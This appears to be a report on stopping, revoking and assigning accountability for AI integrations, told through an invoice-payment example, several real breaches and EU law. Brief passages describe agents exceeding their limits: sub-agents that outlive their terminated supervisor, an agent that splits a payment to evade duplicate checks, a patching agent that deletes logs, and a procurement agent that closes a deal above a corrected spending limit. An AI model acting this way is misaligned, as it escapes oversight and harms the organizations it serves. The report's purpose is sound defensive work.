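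These delays mainly affect companies that want to put AI inside a safety function. ISO/IEC (2024) distinguishes this from using a conventional safety function to guard AI-controlled equipment. For AI inside the safety function, IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) finds that the way developers build AI differs from what conventional standards recommend, so companies have to make alternative safety arguments. A company that keeps AI out of the safety function can build its protection to the published standards now, but it still has to show that the AI controller can't disable that protection or feed it false information.

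## Stopping, revoking and undoing actions across the boundary

Suppose the invoice company discovers that a fraudster has been sending it doctored invoices, and an administrator switches off the assistant. No new records will appear, but the assistant's earlier work can still cause harm. The payment queue holds 300 records that the assistant has already returned, and the automatic rule will pay each one on its due date. A clerk has also copied some of the false account numbers into a spreadsheet and emailed it to another department. In addition, the integration's token still works, so it too could cause harm while the assistant is off.

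Reid and colleagues warn that when someone terminates a supervising AI agent, any sub-agents it started can keep running, unseen and ungoverned. They recommend that a supervisor pass its shutdown signal on to its sub-agents, and that agents also have a time limit after which they stop by themselves. The time limit matters because a supervisor that crashes may never send the signal.

Closing the window may not stop an agent either. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes agent software in which a background program manages the sessions, so a session continues after the user disconnects. Messages to an inactive agent are held until it becomes active again. Letting sessions continue is useful for overnight tasks, but a user could easily believe that disconnecting had ended the task.

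Agents often keep their access even when nobody uses them. Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* reports research by the security vendor Token Security, which found that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used but still had working credentials. The chatbots relied on credentials written directly into the configuration, instead of OAuth, for 51% of their external actions. Such credentials typically work until somebody replaces them, and few people remember to do that for a chatbot they never used.

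### A stop in five steps

To stop the payments, the company has to act on the integration and the payment system as well as the assistant. Different people control each part:

| Step | Who can do it | What can still happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Block new requests | An administrator of the payment system, by closing the queue to the integration | The payment system pays records already in the queue |
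| Revoke credentials | Whoever runs the authorization server, or the bank for credentials it issued | A system that doesn't ask the issuer accepts a revoked token until it expires |
| Cancel queued work | An administrator of the payment system | The bank carries out orders it has already received |
| Halt the external system safely | The operator of the payment system | The bank carries out orders it has already received |
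| Reverse what can be reversed | The bank, the recipient or a court | The recipient has spent the money |

The AI provider appears nowhere in the table, because cutting off access to the model only prevents new output.

Blocking comes first because it is quick and easy to undo, and it keeps the queue from refilling while people work on it. Revoking credentials before cancelling the queue prevents a program with a working token from resubmitting the cancelled payments by another route. The administrator then needs a separate credential for the cancellations because the integration's token no longer works.

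Some systems need a different shutdown order. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a coordinated shutdown that cancels pending work, disables schedules, revokes access and then checks that everything has stopped. Lu warns that a program may be set to start a task when an agent's regular signal stops, in which case someone has to disable the task before stopping the agent.

The fourth step requires care because halting the whole payment system would also stop payments to honest suppliers. If each payment record identifies its source, the operator can hold only the payments that came from the assistant. Equipment that can't shut down safely has to switch to its backup instead.

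Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking a credential doesn't cancel a request that another service has received. Suppose the payment system orders the €3,200 payment to the printing firm, the connection drops, and an administrator revokes the token a minute later. The revocation prevents a second attempt, but the bank may already have made the payment. The company should count the €3,200 as possibly spent until the bank confirms what happened. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) likewise recommends that software check with the service that executes the work before submitting anything again.

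An identifier on each payment lets the bank ignore a repeated order, but Zhou and Zhang note that an AI agent can defeat this protection by changing its plan after a timeout. For example, it might split the bill into two payments of €1,600 or switch to another tool, and the bank would then treat the orders as new.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

The payment system can verify a token's signature and expiry time itself, which is fast but won't detect that the issuer has since revoked the token. Or it can query the issuer before each payment to check that the token is still valid, which OAuth calls *token introspection*.

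With local checks, the token's lifetime limits the damage. The service account can make 400 payments a day, or about 17 an hour if they are spread evenly. If the authorization server issued a one-hour token just before the company revoked access, a thief holding that token could make about 17 more payments of up to €250,000 each, for a total of up to €4.25 million. A ten-minute token would allow about 3 payments, for a total of up to €0.75 million.

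Revocation also takes time to reach the systems that have to enforce it. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest a budget for how many operations can go through on outdated authority:

operations = v × (TTL + δ)

Here v is the rate of operations, TTL is the token's lifetime and δ is the delay before the revocation takes effect. If the company's decision takes five minutes to reach the authorization server, the server could issue a fresh token during that time. The number of payments then rises to about 18 with one-hour tokens and 4 with ten-minute tokens.

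These figures assume the payments are spread out. If the payment system can send its 400 payments in one hour, a thief with a one-hour token could send all of them, worth up to €100 million. With a ten-minute token, a thief could send about 67, worth up to €16.75 million. A company that relies on short token lifetimes therefore also needs an hourly limit on payments.

Short lifetimes help even less if the thief has a *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. The thief can get another ten-minute token whenever the last one expires, until somebody notices the theft and revokes the refresh token.

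### What faster revocation costs

Frequent renewals and checks make the payment system depend on the authorization server that issues its tokens. Suppose that server fails for 30 minutes, and the payment system renews each token only when it expires. If tokens last ten minutes, payments stop within ten minutes of the start of the outage. If they last an hour, there is an even chance that the current token outlasts the outage.

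| Method | Payments possible after revocation | Most the company could lose | Average interruption from a 30-minute failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, checked locally | About 17 | €4.25 million | 7.5 minutes |
| Ten-minute token, checked locally | About 3 | €0.75 million | 25 minutes |
| Asking the issuer before every payment | At most one that had just passed the check | €0.25 million | 30 minutes |

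The company should check with the authorization server before paying each invoice. A 30-minute interruption delays about eight payments that suppliers can wait for, and 400 checks a day are a trivial load for the server. A hospital system that nurses need at any moment, or a service that handles thousands of requests a second, might reasonably accept a few minutes of outdated authority.

The payment system also needs a rule for when the issuer doesn't answer. Refusing the token is the better default for payments, even though every failure of the issuer then stops them. If the system accepted the token anyway, a thief who could block the connection to the issuer could keep using a revoked token.

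A token can also expire in the middle of a task. For example, the integration might mark an invoice as paid in the accounting software and then lose its authority before it orders the payment. The supplier would go unpaid, and the books would not show the error. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends explicit states for such partial failures. Here, the accounting software could mark the invoice "payment ordered" and change this to "paid" only after the bank confirms the payment.

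Providers can also send each other signed notices of security events, such as the end of a user's session, using the Shared Signals Framework from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A system that receives a notice can reject the affected tokens and keep checking all others locally. Revocation then takes effect nearly as fast as it would if the system asked the issuer about every request. But the framework works only between providers that have set up the connection, and a token named in a lost notice remains usable until it expires.

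### Stolen tokens at Drift, Vercel and Composio

Three breaches in 2025 and 2026 involved companies whose AI products held tokens for their customers' other systems. In each case, shutting down the AI product would not have disabled the stolen tokens.

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, and many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own clients. Salesloft said that an intruder accessed its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' OAuth tokens (Infosecurity Magazine, *Salesloft*). Google's investigators found that the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce between August 8 and at least August 18 (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google told The Hacker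 News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. But on August 28, the investigators confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on August 9 to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the integration, and told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

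The breach shows how much quick detection matters. Twelve days passed between the first known data theft and the first mass revocation. At the invoice company's maximum rate, a thief could make 4,800 payments in that time, so it would hardly matter whether 17 or 3 more went through after revocation.

Revocation also couldn't retrieve the exported data. Larsen and colleagues observed the intruder searching the data for passwords and cloud access keys, and believe that credentials were the main target. Revoking Drift's tokens didn't disable those keys, so each affected organization had to find and replace its own. The stop also left customers without the integration between Salesforce and Salesloft until September 7, according to SecurityWeek.

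The breach of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, began at Context.ai, which had offered consumers a workspace where AI agents could act in their other applications. In its *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai says it stopped an intruder in its cloud environment in March and closed that environment. In April, it learned from Vercel and its own further investigation that the intruder had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens before the closure. One of these tokens appears to have been used to access Vercel's Google Workspace.

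Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have let this grant cover its corporate Google Workspace. Context.ai doesn't say whether the intruder used the token before or after the March shutdown. Either way, shutting down Context.ai's servers couldn't cancel a copied token that gave access to Google's servers.

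Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. The intruder could then read some customers' environment variables, settings that often contain secrets such as passwords and keys. Vercel warns customers to replace these secrets before deleting their projects or accounts, because the stolen secrets may still open other systems after the deletion. Vercel declared the incident closed on October 16, about six months after disclosing it.

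Composio (2026) gives the most detail about revocation. The company connects AI agents to other applications, so it stores many customers' credentials. On May 21, 2026, an attacker got into an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's connectors, and used it to reach the automated systems that repair them. The attacker eventually ran code in the environment where Composio executes tools. Composio lists 5,001 leaked GitHub connections and a few dozen others, together about 0.3% of its active connections. The attacker also probably had access to a cache with 5,241 of Composio's own API keys.

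Composio revoked tokens across about 100 applications but could not revoke some, which it puts at under 5% of connections. For example, Google refuses to revoke certain tokens that a company's administrator has approved, even though the tokens still work. Composio also couldn't revoke most API keys from other providers, so users had to replace them. It warned that deleting a connection in its own product doesn't guarantee that the token stops working at the provider. Its staff contacted more than 50 providers, including OpenAI and Notion, so that the providers could revoke exposed credentials themselves. If all the companies had supported a shared signal, it could have carried these warnings automatically.

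Companies that used Composio depended on it to tell them how they were affected. The AI company Hatz AI says in *Composio Tool Deprecation* that Composio's first notice on May 23 indicated Hatz was unaffected. Later that day, Composio recommended that all users replace their API keys and reset their connections. Hatz then disabled the integration and revoked its users' keys "where possible".

Composio's precautions also interrupted legitimate work. Revoking the 5,241 keys may have caused downtime for customers. Composio then deleted every API key created before the night of May 22. It also restricted each customer's keys to the internet addresses that customer had recently used, which locked out some people with valid keys, such as VPN users. The interruptions were probably justified, since Composio didn't know which keys the attacker had.

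### Revoking one delegation among several

A company that is only reorganizing its agents doesn't need to disrupt everybody. But it may be hard to tell which agents should lose access if several agents share another one. Suppose the invoice company's accounts agent and its purchasing agent both delegate supplier checks to the same checking agent. The checking agent passes address lookups to an agent at another firm. The delegations look like this:

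- company → accounts agent → checking agent → lookup agent
- company → purchasing agent → checking agent → lookup agent

The company now withdraws the accounts agent's delegation to the checking agent. Software that treats delegations as a tree would cut off the checking agent and everything below it, so purchasing would lose its supplier checks as well. Liu and colleagues call this *over-revocation*.

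*Under-revocation* is the opposite mistake. If the purchasing agent had never delegated anything, the checking agent and the lookup agent should both lose their authority. But software that can revoke access only within the company would leave the lookup agent's authority in place, because the other firm runs that agent.

VERA avoids both mistakes by withdrawing authority only from agents that have no valid path left:

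T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

G is the whole network of delegations, and e is the delegation the company withdraws. Reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point by an unbroken path, and the backslash means "except those in". In the example, the checking agent and the lookup agent are still reachable through purchasing after the withdrawal, so T(e) is empty and neither agent loses access.

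Software has to apply the rule to simultaneous withdrawals together. If the company withdraws both delegations to the checking agent at once, software that examines each withdrawal separately will find that the other path still exists and revoke nothing. In randomly generated networks, examining withdrawals separately left at least one agent with authority it should have lost in about 21% of cases.

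Liu and colleagues tested the rule on recorded runs of workflows built with LangGraph. Across 1,960 withdrawals, treating the network as a tree gave the right answer 35.7% of the time, and staying within one organization's agents gave it 49.0% of the time. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had another valid path, VERA always preserved the agent's access and the tree method always removed it. VERA was bound to score perfectly because its rule also defined the right answer. The simpler methods' scores are more informative, but the researchers built the workflows themselves, so the scores don't show how often companies would run into these problems.

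VERA assumes that one valid path is enough, so it would give the wrong answer for an agent that needs approval from both accounts and purchasing. It also determines only who should lose authority. Other software must deliver the revocation, so a slow or blocked message could leave the lookup agent active.

The rule is also unsuitable for a compromised agent. If an attacker controls the checking agent, the company should cut it off from purchasing too, even if that delegation is valid. Liu and colleagues accept that broader revocation is appropriate when a key is compromised, as it was at Composio.

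### Actions that cannot be undone

Revoking authority doesn't reverse an action that has already taken effect. In the gym-booking incident that the Australian Signals Directorate described, the AI assistant couldn't put the other customer back on the waiting list. In such a case, the user has to ask the business that runs the booking system to restore the customer's place, and even that doesn't help once the class is over.

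Reid and colleagues note that an organization needs the other side's cooperation, a dispute process or the law to reverse a commitment it has made to another organization, and all of these work at human speed. In their example, a company authorizes a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, somebody notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company then has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

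Checking the limit again just before the purchase would have prevented this. For mistakes that a second check would miss, Reid and colleagues suggest a *clearance period*, when a transaction is on hold and people can still cancel it. They also want people who oversee agents to have the authority to stop them and roll back their staged actions, since a reviewer who can only approve requests can't intervene later.

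A clearance period would work well with the invoice company's tokens. Suppose the payment system holds every order for two hours before sending it to the bank. A thief with a one-hour token could still order about 17 payments after the company revoked access, but all of them would still be on hold when the token expired, so an administrator could cancel them. About 33 earlier orders would also be on hold at the moment of revocation. The delay matters little when suppliers give the company weeks to pay, and a second person could approve exceptions for urgent bills.

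If the money has already gone, the company can only try to compensate for the payment, for example by asking for a refund. A refund is a new transaction that the recipient has to authorize, and a fraudster won't. Information is even harder to recover. The company could also hold outgoing emails for a few minutes, but once the spreadsheet of false account numbers reaches another firm, the company's administrators can't delete that firm's copy.

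## Who answers for an integration run by several parties

An administrator will hold a payment or revoke a token only if somebody has given them that job. Deciding who has the job is harder when several companies run parts of the integration. Suppose the invoice company hired a software firm to build its integration and a payment services company to run its payment system. The payment system then pays the fraudster's copy of the printing firm's €1,800 bill because the assistant's warning again ends up in the notes field.

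Each party can explain why it expected another to catch the mistake:

| Party | What it controls | What it may suppose |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the AI system | The model and its warnings | The customer will act on a warning |
| Integrator (the software firm) | Where each piece of information goes | The payment system checks what it receives |
| Operator of the external system (the payment services company) | The rules for holding and paying | Somebody checked the record before it arrived |
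| User (the clerk) | Which invoices to forward | A system that management approved will stop a false invoice |

All four assumptions are reasonable, but the company has lost €1,800 and still owes the printing firm the same amount. Meta likewise said that its support assistant had worked as intended and blamed a separate code path.

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute describe three reasons an investigation involving several agents may not settle who was at fault. The records may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to find in them, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. The payment to the fraudster is close to the last case. Complete logs would show what every system did, but not which company should have made sure that a warning stops a payment. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest assigning accountability in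 advance to roles, such as the owner of a system or of a particular control.

### Three levels of governance

What a party can reasonably answer for depends on what it can control. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of governance by the minimum set of rules that binds all the agents in an interaction. The invoice assistant isn't an agent by their definition, but the levels fit its integration too:

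| Level | Invoice example | What the company can do alone | What it needs others for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organization governs everything | The company runs the integration and the payment system itself | Set every permission, read every log, test the whole chain and stop any part | Changes to the AI model |
| Federated: several organizations share rules | The software firm and the payment services company have agreed to common terms | Restrict its own requests, review large payments and stop sending records | Logs that fit together, common definitions, joint tests and a delay before payments become final |
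| Open: no common authority | An unknown supplier's AI agent sends invoices and answers questions about them | Narrow what its own systems accept and do, and test them against attacks | Proof of who runs the other agent, and any way to correct or stop it |

At the federated level, each organization's logs cover only what happens within its own boundary. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared system for identifying agents and a common log to which each participant adds signed records of what its own agents did. A signature stops a participant from later giving a different account, but it doesn't prove that the recorded action happened.

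The parties need shared definitions as much as shared logs, because they may use the same field name for different things. The software firm might mark a payment "authorised" when a clerk has approved it, while the payment services company might use "authorised" for any record that arrived with a valid credential. Both systems would accept the record without an error.

At the open level, Reid and colleagues advise treating any unknown agent as a possible attacker, however cooperative it seems. An organization can restrict its own agent to a few harmless actions, or have it deal only with agents that can prove they follow the same voluntary standards. The invoice company would probably restrict its agent, because it can do that without anyone else's cooperation.

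A company can easily misjudge its level. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers or suppliers changes when one of them starts using an agent. If the printing firm has an agent write its invoices and reply to queries, the invoice company is dealing with a system it doesn't govern, even though it has changed nothing itself. A company can also make this mistake internally. Reid and colleagues count a division or team with its own authority as an organization, so an accounts department and an IT department may need shared rules just as two companies would.

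### When an integrator becomes the provider under EU law

European law assigns some of these responsibilities whatever the parties have supposed. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the *provider* of a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as hiring, and those that serve a safety purpose in regulated products, such as many medical devices. Under Article 25, a company that did not develop a system becomes its provider if it does one of the following:

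- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last case is the most relevant to integrations. Suppose the hospital that connected its fluid software to a pump is in Europe, and the software wasn't high-risk before. The hospital has changed what the software is for, and a failure could now injure a patient, so the hospital could become the provider. Paying suppliers' invoices isn't among the listed high-risk uses, so Article 25 probably doesn't affect the invoice company.

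The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the rules on what the original provider must then do for the new one. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. Where relevant, it must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing.

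The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That is fair to a developer who never intended the software for a pump. But a hospital that ignored the restriction could have all the duties of a provider without the documentation needed to fulfil them. An integrator should therefore look for such a restriction before building anything.

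The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party whose AI system, model, tool or service it builds into that system. The agreement has to specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that make free and open-source tools available to the public are exempt, except when they supply general-purpose AI models. Companies that breach the duty to cooperate or the duty to have an agreement can be fined.

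Article 25 does not apply yet. Under the European Union's amended timetable, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under product safety law. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A high-risk system that is on the market before its date is exempt from these rules until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that connected its pump in 2027 might therefore have no duties under Article 25 for years, though medical device law would still apply.

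### Liability for software and connected products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to connect to it.

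A *component* can be a physical part, a piece of software or a *related service*, which is a digital service the product needs to perform one of its functions. The directive gives the example of a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. Internet access doesn't count as a related service, but a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection may be defective.

Whether a manufacturer answers for a component depends on whether the component was within its control. It was if the manufacturer installed or connected it, or authorised or consented to somebody else doing so. Making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a connection isn't enough. For the fluid software and the pump, the result depends on who made the connection:

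| What happened | Who may be liable to an injured patient |
|---|---|
| The pump maker approved the connection, and the software was defective | The pump maker and the software maker |
| The pump had an open port, the hospital made the connection, and the software was defective | The software maker, and possibly the hospital if it substantially modified the pump |
| The software worked as designed, but the pump lacked a limit that people could expect it to have | The pump maker |

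When two companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim all of it from either one. If a court awards a child €600,000, the parents can collect the full sum from the pump maker without working out how much each company contributed. The pump maker can then try to recover a share from the software maker. If the software maker is a small enterprise, the pump maker may have agreed by contract to waive that right, but no contract can reduce what either company owes the child.

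The directive also gives companies a reason to keep good records. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and it must presume that the product is defective if the defendant refuses or if the product lacks a logging function that safety law requires.

The invoice company can't claim under these rules. Only natural persons can, and only for injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data that they don't use for work. A purely financial loss doesn't qualify. The company would have to rely on other law or on its contracts with the software firm and the payment services company, so those contracts need to specify who pays when a warning ends up in the wrong field.

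### What the six cyber security agencies recommend

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published in May 2026 aims to prevent such losses. It treats excessive privilege and unclear accountability as separate risks. Besides the procurement agent that became a confused deputy, the agencies describe a company that lets its security-patching agent write to every file on its devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the employee had no right to ask for that.

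In the agencies' accountability scenario, several agents approve payments or update records together. One plans, another retrieves information and a third executes the action. Each makes only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so when the result is wrong, the organization can't readily explain the error or say who is responsible.

Their main recommendations include the following:

- Define legal accountability and risk ownership in the organization's policies, and assign responsibility for errors clearly.
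- Give each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires, and check permission at every request.
- Let designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and never leave that decision to the agent.
- Keep agents from writing to their own logs or changing their own privileges.
- Start with low-risk tasks, extend access gradually, and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

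The guidance's advice on design is mainly for developers, and its advice on deployment and operation is mainly for vendors and operators of agents. The company that runs an external system may be none of these. For example, a payment services company could reasonably conclude that the guidance is for its customers, even though the company is in the best position to refuse a bad payment.

### Whether to limit agents to low-risk tasks

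The agencies also say that organizations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many organizations already use it for more, and this advice doesn't help them make their present systems safer. The agencies note at the start of their guidance that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Reid and colleagues mention a trial in which the telecommunications company Telstra used agents to detect and repair network outages. They also mention agents that negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits.

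The objection is only partly right. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies, they found mostly internal tools whose output people or programs could check, and tightly restricted agents for customers. So the advice fits much of what companies currently do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also include measures for riskier work, such as requiring both a person and several agents to approve high-stakes actions. They seem to expect that some organizations won't follow the low-risk rule, since these measures would hardly be necessary if everybody did.

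A bigger problem is deciding which tasks are low-risk. Under the automatic rule, reading an invoice can lead to a payment of €250,000, even though the reading itself sounds low-risk. The company should rate the task by the worst action that can follow from its output. That rating may change when somebody alters a rule in the payment system, and the AI supplier would never hear about the change.

### An interface agreement for the invoice company

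The parties can record how they divide the work in an *interface agreement*, a short document about what passes between their systems and who is responsible for it. The shared rules that Reid and colleagues describe for the federated level would include similar terms, along with procedures for disputes and for dividing liability. An agreement for the invoice company might look like this:

| Subject | Terms |
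|---|---|
| Definitions | Amounts are in euros. "No warning" means that the assistant found no difference between the invoice and the details it received. It does not mean that anybody approved the payment. |
| What the AI supplier assumes | Each invoice arrives with the supplier's usual account number. No system treats the assistant's record as an order to pay. |
| What the software firm guarantees | The integration ticks the hold box if there is a warning or if the flag is missing. It sends the clerk's approval and the source of each value with every record. |
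| What the payment services company guarantees | It pays only accounts in the company's supplier records, applies the clerk's limits, and holds each order for two hours before sending it to the bank. |
| What none of them provides | Nobody above checks that the supplier did the work. The company's purchasing department confirms this before a clerk approves the bill. |
| Logs | The AI supplier keeps each output and the model's version. The software firm keeps each record as it arrived and as it left. The payment services company keeps each decision and the rule behind it. All three use the same invoice number and produce their logs within one working day. |
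| Stopping | The software firm can stop new records. The payment services company and the company's finance director can each hold all payments that came from the assistant, at any hour. Whoever discovers a false account tells the others within an hour. |
| Changes that need a review | A different model, a new data field, a new payment rule, a higher limit or a new recipient of the assistant's output. Before the change takes effect, the company sends an invoice with a false account through the whole chain. |
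| Losses | A party that breaks its guarantee pays for the resulting loss. The company bears any other loss. |

The row for what no party provides is the easiest to leave out, because contracts usually list what each party promises. A bill for work the printing firm never did would satisfy every other row. When the company writes this row, it has to notice that it must assign someone to check that billed work was done.

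The review row covers changes that look harmless to the party making them. The payment services company might introduce an automatic rule to save its customers time, without knowing that a clerk used to read the notes field. The agreement requires the company to announce the rule first, and the test invoice would show whether a warning still stops a payment.

Getting everybody to sign may be difficult, because a large AI supplier with thousands of customers is unlikely to negotiate with one of them about invoices. The company can fill in that supplier's row from its published documentation and assume the supplier doesn't provide anything the documentation leaves out. The software firm and the payment services company have fewer customers and more reason to agree, and between them control the steps where the warning got lost.

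A signed agreement doesn't block a payment either. If the software firm promises to tick the hold box but makes a programming error, the money still goes out, and the agreement only strengthens the company's claim for compensation. The company should therefore repeat the test with a false invoice regularly, even if nobody has announced a change.

### Separate controls or one party answerable for everything

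The main objection to giving each system its own authorization, safety functions and means of control is that no one may be responsible for some failures. Separate checks can also make people less careful. Suppose the software firm and the payment services company each check account numbers, and each check catches 90% of false accounts. If the checks fail independently, only 1 false account in 100 gets past both. But if each company trusts the other and becomes less careful, so that each check catches only 60%, 16 in 100 get past both. A single check that catches 90% would let through 10. Two equally good checks let fewer through than that single check only if each catches more than about 68%.

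If one party were answerable for the whole integration, it would have a reason to look for such gaps. People outside the arrangement would also benefit. The printing firm wants its €1,800 and shouldn't have to find out which of the company's contractors misplaced a warning. The European Union's liability rules apply the same reasoning. They let an injured person claim full compensation from the manufacturer of the finished product, even for defects in components, if those components were within the manufacturer's control.

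But a party can't prevent errors in systems it has no access to. If the AI supplier had to answer for every payment, it would need to know the clerk's limits, inspect the supplier records and be able to stop the bank order. That access would create a new route to the money. Without it, the AI supplier could only raise its prices or refuse such customers. A small software firm might accept responsibility for everything and then be unable to cover a single wrong payment of €250,000. The other parties might also check less once they knew somebody else would pay.

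The two ideas are compatible if the parties separate operating the controls from answering for the result. The payment services company can keep its own rules and power to stop payments, while the invoice company answers to the printing firm for the whole arrangement. The invoice company is the natural choice because it chose the other parties, decided to connect the systems and can order them disconnected. Its finance director, who approved the integration, could take this role, with the authority to demand tests and logs from every contractor. The invoice company can then recover its losses from whichever contractor broke its guarantee.

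This arrangement works less well as the company has less control. At the singular level, the finance director can order any change directly. At the federated level, the director depends on terms that the contractors have accepted. At the open level, the company can still answer for what its own systems accept and pay, but it can't take responsibility for an unknown supplier's agent and may not be able to hold anyone else responsible for that agent.
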